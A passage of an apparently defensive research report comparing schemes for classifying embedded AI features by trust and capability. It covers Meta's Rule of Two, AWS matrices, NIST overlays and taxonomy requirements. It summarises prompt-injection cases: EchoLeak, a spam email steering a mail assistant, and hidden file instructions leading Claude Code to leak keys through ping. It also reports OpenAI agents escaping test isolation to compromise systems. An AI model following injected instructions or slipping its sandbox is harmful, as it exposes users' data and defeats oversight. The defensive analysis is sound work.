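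Agency and autonomy rise together in the table, although AWS points out that an agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. The refund agent, for example, has the autonomy of Scope 4 if it starts work whenever a ticket arrives, but it can take only one kind of action, up to $200 at a time. The controls for Scope 4 would be excessive, and those for Scope 2 depend on an approver, which this agent doesn't have. Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, proposed a multi-dimensional version a few weeks after AWS published the original. Even just rating agency and autonomy separately would be an improvement.

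Scope 1 has a different weakness. AWS defines it by the inability to change anything, but a read-only component can still leak data. In EchoLeak, Copilot's search assistant only read some mail and wrote an answer, and the user's browser then sent the data out.

A setting can also move a component between scopes. One guideline that Schneider and colleagues collected recommends a switch that turns an AI component's automatic actions into suggestions for a person to review. An administrator who used this switch to change an agent from suggestions to automatic actions would move it from Scope 2 to Scope 3 without any new code.

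Both matrices are better evidence of what practitioners find useful than of what works. AWS reports that its customers have adopted the first and that OWASP and CoSAI refer to it, but gives no results from organisations that used it. AWS also sells the services it recommends for several of the controls.

### By life-cycle stage and destination

*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) sorts controls by when an organisation needs them. The RAND guide covers all types of AI and divides a system's life into design, development, deployment and operation. For operation, it also distinguishes AI integrated into an organisation's internal products from AI integrated into external ones. Within each stage, it orders the controls by how much risk they could reduce, based on published lists of threats.

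Sorting by stage does little to separate the controls. In RAND's overview, 11 of the 15 families of controls appear in all four stages. The other four are runtime monitoring, output checks, secure deployment and decommissioning. RAND repeats families on purpose, because the same safeguard may take a different form at each stage. For example, access control protects the training environment during development, while in operation it also covers the interface that users reach. The overview could work well as a timetable for a team building a model, but three of the four stages are already over for a customer whose supplier has just added a finished feature.

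The split by destination looks more promising for embedded AI, but the two lists are nearly the same. Of the 23 controls that RAND gives for internal products, 19 appear with the same wording in the list for external products. The differences are these:

| Only for internal products | Only for external products |
|---|---|
| Restrict the model's interface to authorised users | Give each application its own access token and minimal privileges |
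| Detect and block suspicious traffic | Keep people from copying the weights |
| Watch for unusual inputs and outputs | Replace the model with a less capable one |
| Encrypt data in transit | Define the model's role, and check its output with ordinary code |
| | Audit and update third-party parts |

Some of these differences make sense. A company that ships weights to customers has more reason to worry about copying than one that keeps them in its own building. Others are hard to explain, since data travelling to an external product needs encryption at least as much as internal data does. RAND also sets baseline controls for every system, which may fill some of the gaps.

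The split fails for the refund agent because whether a product is internal is a poor guide to whose text reaches the model. If the company runs the ticketing program only for its own support staff, the agent is part of an internal product. The company would then use the list that omits checking the model's output with ordinary code, the control that keeps a bad refund below $200. But the agent reads emails from customers, so it is exposed to strangers who never log in.

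### By what the component can touch

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) needs only three yes-or-no answers. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

The three yes-or-no answers give eight combinations, and the rule allows seven. An agent with all three properties needs at least some supervision, either a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta presents the rule as necessary until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Models have improved a lot since October 2025, but attackers still sometimes get past even the most resistant ones, so the reason for the rule still applies.

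Meta's rule builds on Willison's combination of private data, malicious text and a way to send data out. It widens the third element to include making changes, so it also covers agents that delete files or pay money without sending any data to the attacker.

What makes the rule useful is that a "yes" to all three leads straight to a choice of designs. Meta's main example is an email assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. A spam message could tell it to forward private mail to an attacker. The developer can prevent this by accepting mail only from trusted senders, by keeping the assistant away from real private data, or by having a person check each draft before it goes to an unknown recipient. Meta gives three more examples, each with a different property restricted:

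| Agent | Keeps | Restricts | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | A and B | C | A person confirms bookings and payments, and the agent doesn't visit web addresses it has made up |
| Web research assistant | A and C | B | The browser runs in a sandbox without saved logins, and the agent gets little private information |
| Internal coding agent | B and C | A | A filter admits only data from approved authors |

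An agent can also change its combination of properties during a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts by browsing the web, then loses its ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems.

Under the rule, the refund agent has all three properties because it reads customers' emails, sees order records and pays out money. The reply drafter has only the first two as long as an employee sends the replies. If the company lets it send routine replies by itself, it gains the third and needs supervision. Its classification under the rule therefore changes when the danger does, which is not the case with the bill of materials or AWS's first matrix.

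The questions are harder to answer correctly than they look. Someone who looked only at Copilot's list of tools before EchoLeak could have answered "no" to the third question, because replying to an employee doesn't involve sending anything out, but the browser that displayed the reply did send data. The question has to cover the whole product, including the code that displays the output. The travel assistant's restriction on made-up web addresses would have blocked this kind of leak if the developer had also applied it to images.

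The yes-or-no answers also don't reflect scale. A refund limit of $200 counts as a "yes", and so does one of $20,000. The same is true of access to one customer's order and access to the entire customer database. Meta doesn't define "reliable" validation, so the ticketing company could argue that its payment code is enough because it checks the order and the amount. Relying on that code would probably be acceptable with a $200 limit but reckless with a $20,000 one.

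Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges, spam or false statements in an answer, and that a person may approve a warning without reading it. It also acknowledges that some desirable agents don't fit the rule, such as those that run in the background, where asking for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Evoke Security (2025), a security company, calls the rule a good starting point but insufficient, and recommends mapping the whole workflow and modelling the threats to it. The criticism is fair, but this fuller analysis would give up the rule's main advantage, which is that a developer can apply it in a few minutes.

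According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), Meta's diagram labels every overlap of two properties "Safe". That label is inaccurate, because a hijacked research assistant that can submit forms to any website could still send spam or attack other people's sites without touching its owner's data. "Less dangerous" would have been accurate and consistent with the limits that Meta lists in the text.

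### By questionnaire

HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies security programmes, lets companies that already undergo one of its general assessments add an AI assessment. The company states which of its systems have AI capabilities, chooses which of those to include, and answers three tailoring questions. Its answers determine which requirements an assessor will check. SISA, a security company that helps clients prepare, says the tailoring depends on factors including the type of AI model and the sensitivity of the data.

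According to HITRUST, the AI part of its certification adds at most 44 requirements and covers generative, predictive and rule-based AI. It could therefore include the priority predictor, which Weber, AWS and Meta leave out. Unlike in the other schemes, an outside assessor checks the result. HITRUST (2026) describes the certification as a way for providers to show that they sufficiently mitigate threats to the AI they have deployed.

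A company passes the AI part of the less demanding assessment if it averages at least 83 out of 100 across its AI requirements, so it can pass despite a serious failure. With 44 requirements, a company could score 100 on 37 and zero on the other seven and still average 84, even if one of those seven was the most important for its refund agent. However, HITRUST requires a plan to correct gaps in some cases, and the company must also pass the general assessment to get the AI certificate.

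The certification isn't available to a company that buys a "summarise" button as part of someone else's online software. Only providers of AI systems can get it, so the company has to persuade the supplier to apply. The supplier is the right party to assess because it can see the prompt and the code. But the customer decides which mailboxes the button can read, and the supplier's certificate doesn't cover that decision.

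Tailoring by system is also rather coarse. The ticketing program is one system with three very different features. If the company answers for the whole program, the most demanding feature could add requirements that make little sense for the predictor. Weber's rule of classifying each component separately would avoid this. Hodgson and colleagues also provide a questionnaire that recommends controls based on the user's answers, and it would have the same problem with a product that contains several AI features.

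### Which properties recur?

The most common property is a component's power to act, which four of the seven schemes fully include. These schemes started from very different problems, such as describing software, protecting factory workers and stopping data theft, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that the property matters. Only Meta's scheme sorts directly by whose text the model reads, although this property is central to prompt injection.

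None of the schemes combines who controls the model with what the component can do. The two AWS matrices together would describe the reply drafter as built on someone else's model and subject to approval. A team would still have to record separately that strangers write the drafter's input and that its context may contain customer records. Meta's questions cover those two facts, but not whether the company or its supplier can fix a problem.

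In the table, "partly" means that a scheme records something related without sorting by the property itself.

| Property | Weber | TR 5469 | AWS, generative | AWS, agentic | RAND | Meta | HITRUST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of model or technology | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Who controls the model | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Whose text or data the model receives | Partly | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
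| Access to sensitive data | Partly | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Power to act | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Check before the output takes effect | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Life-cycle stage | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Class leads to particular controls | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

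## Do AI components need a scheme of their own?

Most of these schemes begin by separating AI from other software, but some security specialists doubt that this is a useful first step. NIST, Google and six national cyber security agencies would rather extend the frameworks that organisations already use. Researchers at RAND and Cisco want frameworks written specifically for AI. Specialists in systems security would ignore whether a component is AI and assess it by how far anyone can trust its output and what it can do.

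### Extending existing frameworks

NIST makes a practical case for building on SP 800-53 controls, since many organisations already run them and have processes for planning and assessing them. Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Project*, add that assessors could keep using the accompanying assessment guide. For model poisoning, they list 11 existing controls as examples, including least privilege and supply chain checks. Organisations then look for AI risks that their current controls miss, so NIST doesn't assume those controls are enough.

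In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from five countries want organisations to handle AI security within established cyber security frameworks, because AI systems run on ordinary software and hardware and face many of the same threats.

One of their scenarios closely resembles the ticketing program. A company's agent sorts support tickets and looks up customer accounts. The company adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and an attacker compromises it. Because the system checked the agent's permissions only at startup, the attacker can use the agent's account functions and then reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. None of these steps requires prompt injection. If an AI team were responsible for the agent and a security team for the network, each might assume that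 the other had checked the connection between them.

In *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, Grzelak, Olive and Pande warn against separating AI and security expertise. They describe how Google extends its vulnerability management, attack detection, threat intelligence and red teaming to AI. They also concede that some habits don't carry over, since a few successful tests aren't enough to rely on and nobody can review every change to billions of training examples.

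The agencies concede more by calling for AI-specific practices alongside established controls, describing the relevant standards as immature, and advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That advice suggests they have limited confidence that existing frameworks can secure a more powerful agent.

### Building frameworks for AI

The case for separate frameworks is that some AI flaws have no close counterpart in conventional software. Most of the flaws that Alhajjar and colleagues list come from training, so a process designed to find and patch coding errors may have nothing to patch. Chang and colleagues argue that even the existing AI lists each cover only part of the problem.

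*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) similarly argues that AI has no widely accepted standard for categorising its weaknesses, whereas conventional IT has CVE, CWE and CVSS. It describes the existing efforts for AI as "incomplete or inconsistent". This supports developing a better AI framework, but it also shows that several attempts have failed to produce an agreed one.

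Few supporters of a separate scheme for AI want it completely separate from existing ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that agents pose problems existing frameworks weren't designed for, such as errors that build up over many steps until the agent exceeds its task. It still recommends SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001 for the infrastructure. Alhajjar and colleagues want criteria for adding AI weaknesses to existing vulnerability management, which is close to NIST's approach.

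### Ignoring the label

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, proposes treating the model the way an operating system treats an unknown program. The model can request any action, but a reference monitor, a small piece of code outside the model, checks each request against a policy and allows or refuses it. A user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and nothing the model reads can make it more permissive. The design is meant to be secure even if the model is hijacked or secretly backdoored.

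*Bounded Agents* (2026) classifies every component as trusted or untrusted according to whether an attacker can influence it. Model outputs, retrieved documents and messages from other agents are all untrusted. For example, a customer's email and the refund agent's response to it are both untrusted, while the payment code that enforces the $200 limit is trusted.

Supporters of this approach disagree about whether the model belongs in the trusted computing base, the parts whose compromise would undermine the whole system's security. *SoK* (2026) calls the language model an "untrusted code generator" but includes its weights and system prompt in the base. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves the model out. *SoK*'s more cautious position suits the priority predictor better. A monitor can stop a forbidden refund, but it can't detect a wrong urgency score, so the company still has to protect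 the weights.

### What share of reported flaws are ordinary?

If nearly all flaws in AI products were ordinary software flaws, AI components would have little need for a separate framework. Three studies provide relevant counts. Maugeri used a group of language model agents to sort CVE records. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) had five researchers check whether an attacker needs the model to do something. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) studied security advisories on GitHub and labelled some by hand with OWASP's ten risk categories.

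| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maugeri | About 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025 | 1.57% concern AI: 1.05% are conventional supply chain flaws and 0.52% involve attacks on AI |
| Ma and colleagues | 2,888 flaws in 230 open-source AI components | 116 are related to language models, and 41 of those need the model to act |
| Shifat and colleagues | 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026, with 100 labelled by hand | 18 of the 100 involve prompt injection |

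Most flaws in the first two studies are ordinary ones, but the size of that majority depends on which flaws are counted. Among flaws connected to AI, about a third are specific to it in both Maugeri's count (0.52 out of 1.57) and Ma's (41 out of 116). Of all the flaws reported in the components that Ma and colleagues examined, only 1.4% are specific to AI. Their paper also cites an earlier dataset in which the model was necessary for only 11 of 1,229 flaws.

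Two of their examples show how they distinguish attacks that need a model's output from those that don't. In the Transformers library, a crafted model file could run an attacker's code while the program loaded it. The flaw is in AI software, but the attack doesn't require the model to produce anything. In Langroid, a toolkit for building language model applications, the attack depends on the model's output, because the attacker could get the model to write a malicious expression that the program then evaluated as code.

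Flaws of the second kind are rare, but 21 of the 41 are rated critical, a larger share than in any comparison group. So supporters of AI-specific frameworks can fairly reply that counting flaws understates the problem.

However, the way the flaws were fixed supports their opponents' view. Ma and colleagues sort the 41 flaws by what the program does with the model's output. In 20 cases the program runs the output as code, and in the others it uses the output for database queries, tool calls, web pages or similar operations. Developers fixed the flaws by changing the surrounding code rather than by retraining a model. The flaws involve AI in that an attack needs a model, but the remedy is for the program to treat the model's output as untrusted.

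The hand-labelled advisories also support this. The overlaps that Shifat and colleagues report imply that 13 of the 18 prompt injection cases also involved unsafe handling of output or an AI component with too much power. Their broader conclusion, that they found no new class of coding weakness, is less persuasive because they counted the CWE types already assigned to the advisories, which is unlikely to reveal a weakness that CWE doesn't list.

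These studies also leave out much of what matters for embedded AI:

- Two of them cover open-source projects, mostly tools for building AI, so they reveal little about a single AI feature in a commercial product.
- Like CVE counts in general, they miss many flaws in hosted services and any poisoning that nobody noticed.
- Some flaws have nowhere to go. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities.

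The total also depends on the definition of an AI flaw. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025, or 4.42% of that year's total, nearly three times Maugeri's share for 2021 to 2025. The categories also overlap in real attacks. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) describes a conventional code injection flaw that lets an attacker carry out a prompt injection by changing a model's input. The counts are therefore good evidence that AI products need ordinary security, but they do little to show that AI-specific flaws cause little of the harm.

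### Can ordinary designs contain prompt injection?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares 11 real attacks on agents with long-established security principles. All 11 violated secure information flow, the principle that sensitive data must not reach places not cleared to receive it. At least six also violated least privilege.

In one case, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needed a person's approval to run many commands that could send data out, but not to run "ping", which checks whether another computer is reachable. Instructions hidden in a file made the agent read secret keys and put them in the address it pinged. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker. A stricter list of permitted commands would have stopped this without any improvement in the model.

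However, a missing control is easy to find after an attack, and the principle violated in all 11 cases is among the hardest to apply. Information flow control labels data and follows it through a program, but it can no longer follow the data once it enters a language model's context.

One design, CaMeL, avoids this problem by keeping the important decisions outside the model's free-form output. According to the Frontier Model Forum, CaMeL turns the user's command into a program in a restricted language. A custom interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces the security policy. In the ticketing program, such a policy could require a refund's destination to come from the order record, not the email, but the interpreter still couldn't verify whether the customer's complaint was true.

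CaMeL partly supports both sides. Tracking data and enforcing a policy are old ideas, but this way of applying them to language models was new, and a company relying only on SP 800-53 wouldn't find it there.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies writing the policy as another difficulty. An Android app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. A general-purpose agent may get a different task every hour, in ordinary language, and its permissions have to change with the task. This problem is much smaller for most embedded AI. The refund agent, like an Android app, does one job, so the company can write its policy once.

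#### The cost in function

Containment usually makes an agent less useful, and Meta tells developers to compare designs by user friction and lost capabilities. For the refund agent, each way of satisfying Meta's rule has a serious drawback. If the agent reads only emails from trusted senders, it can't serve the public. Without order records, it can't check a purchase. If an employee approves every refund, the company loses much of the benefit of automation. With 400 refunds a day at 30 seconds each, approvals would take more than three hours a day.

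Checking the order and enforcing the $200 limit in code removes far less functionality, but an attacker may sometimes get a refund that the rules allow. The company has to decide whether that risk is acceptable for its business, and the answer would be different for an agent that could delete customer accounts.

The Frontier Model Forum doubts that fixed limits alone can balance security and usefulness well, so it adds classifiers that detect attacks. This is the best argument for AI-specific defences in a contained system. A model that resists injection well, as Claude Opus 5 did in the tests Schneier reported, lets a company give an agent more freedom at the same risk.

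#### When the containment fails

Containment depends on the code that enforces it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal tests with reduced safeguards, got around their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. The paper argues that the monitor and sandbox must withstand a hostile model, just as an operating system must withstand a hostile program. That standard is reasonable, but a leading AI company failed to meet it in this incident.

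The enforcement can also be unreliable if developers build it from models. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that nobody can prove a language model will always enforce a policy correctly. Meta is nevertheless researching "oversight agents" that could take over some human approvals. Such an agent might catch many attacks, but it would have the same limitation.

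### The burden of a second framework

NIST chose to build on existing frameworks after feedback from a workshop, according to its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. Attendees of NIST workshops are likely to use NIST's frameworks already, so their preference is weak evidence of what other people would prefer.

Cisco's survey figures can be used to argue for or against a new framework. Chang and colleagues report that 33% of companies have a formal plan for managing the changes that come with AI adoption and that 29% consider themselves fully equipped against AI threats, and they present this as a reason for a new framework. But a company without such a plan seems unlikely to maintain a second security programme.

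A second audit would also repeat work. Pillitteri and Vassilev's controls against model poisoning include least privilege, change control and system monitoring, which a security team normally checks for the server that runs the model. An AI auditor would have to examine many of the same permissions and logs. HITRUST avoids some of this duplication by attaching its AI requirements to a general assessment.

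These points suggest that duplication is wasteful, but they don't establish what a second audit costs or how many companies would complete one. Extending existing controls also takes time, and while NIST works on its agent overlay, a company that adds an agent can get more specific help from OWASP or MITRE. The best argument for NIST's approach is that more organisations may adopt an addition to controls they already run, even if it arrives late, than a separate list published sooner.

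### Combining the three approaches

For embedded AI, the evidence favours keeping one security programme and setting the strictness of controls by how far the company can trust a component and what that component can do. The fixes that Ma and colleagues studied support this approach. So does the narrow scope of most embedded features, which makes it possible to write down their limits. The approach would also sensibly put a conventional plug-in from an unknown supplier under the same strict limits as an AI component with the same powers.

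AI components still need to be labelled as such, because a team can't judge how far to trust an output without knowing whether it comes from a trained model. Some work is also needed only for trained models, such as tracing training data and repeating attack tests after a model changes. The AI-specific lists are useful as a source of threats and tests for the existing security programme. The agencies and the Frontier Model Forum already combine the AI-specific and conventional approaches in much this way, though each starts from a different one.

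Records of incidents in finished products, including hosted ones, would be the evidence most likely to change this verdict, if they showed which limits were in force outside the model. The case for a separate AI framework would be much stronger if serious harm often occurred even though those limits worked correctly, for example through false answers or poisoned scores that no rule could catch.

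## What must a classification scheme for AI capabilities do?

A company that sets controls according to how far it can trust a component and what the component can do has to sort components into classes on both counts. Two employees who look at the same feature should choose the same class, and should be able to identify the right controls from it. Security researchers have tried for decades to build such classes, mostly for flaws and attacks, and have found it harder than it appears.

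### Lessons from flaws and attacks

In the 1990s, organisations couldn't easily combine their reports of computer attacks, because each used its own terms. Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, proposed a shared vocabulary and listed six properties that the classes in a satisfactory taxonomy should have:

- Mutually exclusive: an item in one class belongs to no other.
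- Exhaustive: together, the classes cover every possibility.
- Unambiguous: the definitions leave no doubt about where an item goes.
- Repeatable: anyone who classifies the item again gets the same result.
- Accepted: the classes are logical and intuitive enough for general use.
- Useful: the classes give some insight into the subject.

Howard and Longstaff expected every taxonomy to fall short on some of these, because a taxonomy only approximates reality and security information is often imprecise. They criticized plain lists of terms more strongly. One list of 24 attacks included both viruses and logic bombs (malicious code that waits for a trigger), but a virus can contain a logic bomb, so one attack can fit two entries. A complete list would also be too long to use and wouldn't show how the attacks are related. OWASP's top-ten lists are short, but their entries still overlap.

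Schemes with several dimensions did slightly better in Howard and Longstaff's review. Landwehr and colleagues had sorted flaws by how, when and where they entered a program. Howard and Longstaff objected that some of the terms had no accepted definition and that a real attack would fit several classes at once, but conceded that Landwehr and colleagues would probably classify each part of an attack separately. Classifying the parts separately would suit EchoLeak, which exploited several gaps that each needed a different fix.

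Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, wanted a taxonomy to give every security flaw exactly one place, as biological taxonomy does for species. They showed that three existing schemes each allowed more than one way to classify the same two flaws.

One cause of such disagreement is that people describe a flaw at different levels. An old flaw in xterm, a terminal program for Unix, is an example. Xterm ran with full system privileges, so before it wrote to a log file, it checked whether the user had permission to write there. Just after the check, an attacker could replace the file with a link to the password file. Somebody could blame the program for relying on an outdated check, or the operating system for not letting a program check and open a file in one step. Both descriptions are right, but they belong in different classes and lead to different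 fixes.

The ticketing program's refund agent has the same problem. If it pays out $200 because of an instruction in a customer's email, one analyst could blame the model for following the instruction, another the payment code for accepting the request, and another the company for not requiring approval. Unless the scheme's rules specify the level of description, careful analysts will keep disagreeing.

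In *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) reviewed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies and found that the researchers had mostly worked ad hoc. They propose a method that starts with who will use the taxonomy and for what, because that determines which properties matter. For example, a buyer who cares about processing power needs a different taxonomy of computers from one who cares about how people use them. For embedded AI, the user is a security team choosing controls, so every property in the scheme should affect how much harm the component could do or who could limit it.

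The designers then alternate between grouping real examples by what they have in common and deriving properties from theory, which they check against real examples. They stop when a round adds nothing new, every value has at least one example, and the result seems concise, comprehensive, explanatory, easy to extend and detailed enough to tell the items apart.

One of these stopping conditions, from Nickerson and colleagues, would remove any value that has no known example. This suits security badly because a value for components that can widen their own permissions might have no example in a company today and several next year. The designers should keep such a value and mark it as untested.

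The method also doesn't guarantee a good result. *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers applied it inconsistently and needed more guidance on evaluating finished taxonomies.

### Requirements for embedded AI

The failures of existing frameworks suggest seven requirements for a scheme that a security team could use on an ordinary product.

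| Requirement | Earlier failure |
|---|---|
| Classify a capability in its setting, not a model or a product | A questionnaire for the whole ticketing program treats three very different features alike |
| Use several facets, not one tree | A résumé screener moves to a different NIST overlay when its supplier changes the type of model, even if its powers stay the same |
| Let a buyer answer without access to the model, and define what follows from "unknown" | Generated AI bills of materials leave many fields empty |
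| Attach named controls to each class | NIST's AI RMF refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them |
| List the events that force reclassification | Turning off a model's reasoning mode can double the attack success rate without any change to the code |
| Include rules for dangerous combinations | Copilot could read strangers' emails, search private files and display images, and EchoLeak needed all three |
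| Measure whether different people choose the same class | Similar injection flaws in GitLab and Mattermost got different CWE types |

A capability's setting includes whose text the component receives, what data it can reach and what happens to its output. "Drafts replies to customers' emails for an employee to send" describes a capability in its setting. The model's name can't replace this description, because the same model could also run the refund agent. Alhajjar and colleagues recommend assessing risk component by component so that designers can see where risk clusters, but even one component can have several capabilities. If the reply drafter sends routine replies itself and leaves the rest to an employee, the company should classify these as two capabilities. A practical rule is to split a feature whenever two of its uses would get different answers to any of the scheme's questions.

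A facet is one independent property by which a scheme sorts items, such as the power to act. In a tree, later questions depend on earlier answers, so changing an early answer can move a component to a branch with different questions. With facets, a company can change one answer and keep the rest. Facets are also easier to define, because six facets with three values each need 18 definitions, while a tree with a separate class for every combination would need 729 (3^6).

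Each capability should get exactly one value per facet. Weber's rule of choosing the predominant value when several fit is fine for describing software, but it is unsafe for security because an attacker will use any action that works, even one the software rarely takes. An assistant that almost always drafts messages but occasionally sends one should therefore count as able to send.

A buyer can often find out from the settings, the contract and a trial account which mailboxes an assistant can read, whether strangers can write to them, and whether a person approves the result. The scheme's questions should cover facts like these, which can be checked without seeing inside the component. Any answer still missing should count as the riskiest value until somebody provides evidence for a better one. If a blank counted as "no", the supplier that disclosed least would get the lightest controls.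 Counting it as the riskiest value would also give suppliers a commercial reason to answer.

NIST's template for its AI overlays links each control to numbered attacks in the taxonomy and to stages of the life cycle. It has no field for the product property that makes the control necessary, and a classification scheme could supply one. For example, "can pay out money" could lead to AC-06, with the specific instruction that the agent may refund only the orders of the customer whose email it is reading. The scheme should also name who carries out each control. If only the supplier can carry out a control, the buyer needs a contract clause requiring it or must switch the feature off.

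No company can reclassify every feature every day, so the scheme should list the events after which somebody has to answer the questions again:

- The component gets a new tool, permission or source of data.
- Somebody removes an approval step or raises a limit.
- New groups of people can write text that the component reads.
- The component's output goes somewhere new, such as to another AI component.
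- The company or its supplier replaces the model or changes its settings.
- A test or an incident contradicts an earlier answer.

A new model may not change any of the answers, but the company still has to repeat its attack tests. Suppliers don't announce every change, so each classification needs an expiry date. After that date, the answers that depend on the supplier should count as unknown.

### Why the highest rating is not enough

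US federal agencies already combine several ratings when they choose a baseline. The rule comes from NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), which security staff usually call FIPS 199. An organisation first rates each type of information in a system. Low means that a loss would have a limited effect, moderate a serious one, and high a severe or catastrophic one. The ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability together form the security category (SC):

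SC contract information = {(confidentiality, MODERATE), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, LOW)}

For the system as a whole, each of the three gets the highest rating that any information type has. If the confidentiality ratings are r₁ to rₙ, the system's confidentiality rating is max(r₁, …, rₙ). NIST calls this the high water mark and gives the example of a purchasing system:

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
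|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive contract information | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Routine administrative information | Low | Low | Low |
| Whole system | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

An organisation may rate only confidentiality as "not applicable", and only for an information type, such as material it has already published. A whole system can't have that rating, because its own files and functions always need some protection. A scheme for AI needs a similar restriction, or people will write "not applicable" when they mean "unknown".

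Taking the highest rating works well for stored data. If a hospital adds its canteen menu to a server of medical records, the records are just as sensitive as before. The rule is also simple, and two people who start from the same ratings will always get the same result.

But the rule can't express that some properties are dangerous only together. Suppose the ticketing company has three small AI features that share no data, then replaces them with one assistant. The company rates customers' emails and order records as moderate for confidentiality and its public help pages as low.

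| Component | Reads strangers' text | Reads order records | Contacts outside websites | Highest confidentiality rating | Could an email make it leak the records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email sorter | Yes | No | No | Moderate | No |
| Order search for employees | No | Yes | No | Moderate | No |
| Link checker for the help pages | No | No | Yes | Low | No |
| One assistant that does all three jobs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moderate | Yes |

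The program's confidentiality rating is moderate both before and after the change, so the company starts from the same baseline. No other outcome is possible because the combined rating is the highest of the individual ratings, which means three acceptable ratings always produce an acceptable result.

It is reasonable for FIPS 199 to measure how bad a loss would be and not how likely, because NIST tells organisations to use the category together with information about threats and vulnerabilities. The moderate rating for order records already accounts for the harm a leak would do. The weakness is that the category also determines the baseline controls, so an organisation starts from the same ones whether or not a stranger has a path to the records.

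The rating can also underestimate the harm itself. In a footnote, NIST acknowledges that running programs need protection too and that organisations could categorise them separately, but for simplicity it assumes that the information types already represent the worst case. This is sensible for a program that stores and displays records, but an agent's actions can do more damage than the records it reads would suggest. An agent that wrongly issued 5,000 refunds of $200 in a night would cost the company $1 million, even though each refund is a minor loss. The category would reflect that total only if somebody had considered it when rating the integrity of payment data.

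Managers can correct the result by hand. In NIST's example of a power plant, the highest confidentiality rating for a control system is low, but the managers raise it to moderate because an intruder could learn how the system works. A cautious manager at the ticketing company could also raise the assistant's rating. Another manager might not, and the scheme would then fail Howard and Longstaff's repeatability test.

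#### Rules for combinations

A combination rule, such as Meta's Rule of Two, applies only when a component has several properties at once. The failures of ordinary controls suggest more rules of this kind. If a supplier can replace the model without notice and the component acts without approval, past tests offer little assurance, so the surrounding code must enforce the limits. If a component learns from data that outsiders supply and its score triggers payments, the company must check new training data and require something besides the score before paying.

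A scheme with six facets doesn't need a separate rule for each of its 729 combinations. Most controls, such as logging for every component that can act, can depend on a single value. The designers then look for dangerous combinations among the 15 pairs and 20 triples of facets, which a group of specialists can discuss in a day or two.

The rules also have to cover components that pass data to each other. Suppose the company stops the refund agent from reading customers' emails and gives it only another language model's summaries of them. A hidden instruction could survive in a summary, so the agent still receives strangers' text. The output of any component that reads outside text should therefore count as outside text too, unless ordinary code reduces it to something that can't carry an instruction. A priority score from 1 to 5 would qualify, although a customer could still influence the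 score.

### Do different people choose the same class?

Designers can measure repeatability by having two people classify the same items separately. The share of items on which they agree is easy to calculate but can mislead, because two people who put almost everything in the same class will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two reviewers sort 100 AI features into a strict class and a standard class:

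| | Second reviewer: strict | Second reviewer: standard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: strict | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| First reviewer: standard | 8 | 74 | 82 |
| Total | 19 | 81 | 100 |

They agreed on 85 features, so p_o is 0.85. If each had assigned the same number of features to each class at random, they would have agreed on 0.18 × 0.19 + 0.82 × 0.81, or about 0.70, of the features. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 0.5. Of the 26 features that at least one reviewer called strict, both called only 11 strict. A company that relied on either reviewer alone could easily give a dangerous feature the lighter controls.

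Lower raw agreement can produce a higher kappa. In *VICBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting vulnerabilities in code, two annotators tried to identify the change that introduced each of 100 flaws. They agreed on 71, but they had to choose from a median of 1,690 changes, so the agreement expected by chance (p_e) was 1.15% and kappa was 0.707. A target such as "85% agreement" therefore means little without p_e.

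#### Experiments with CVSS

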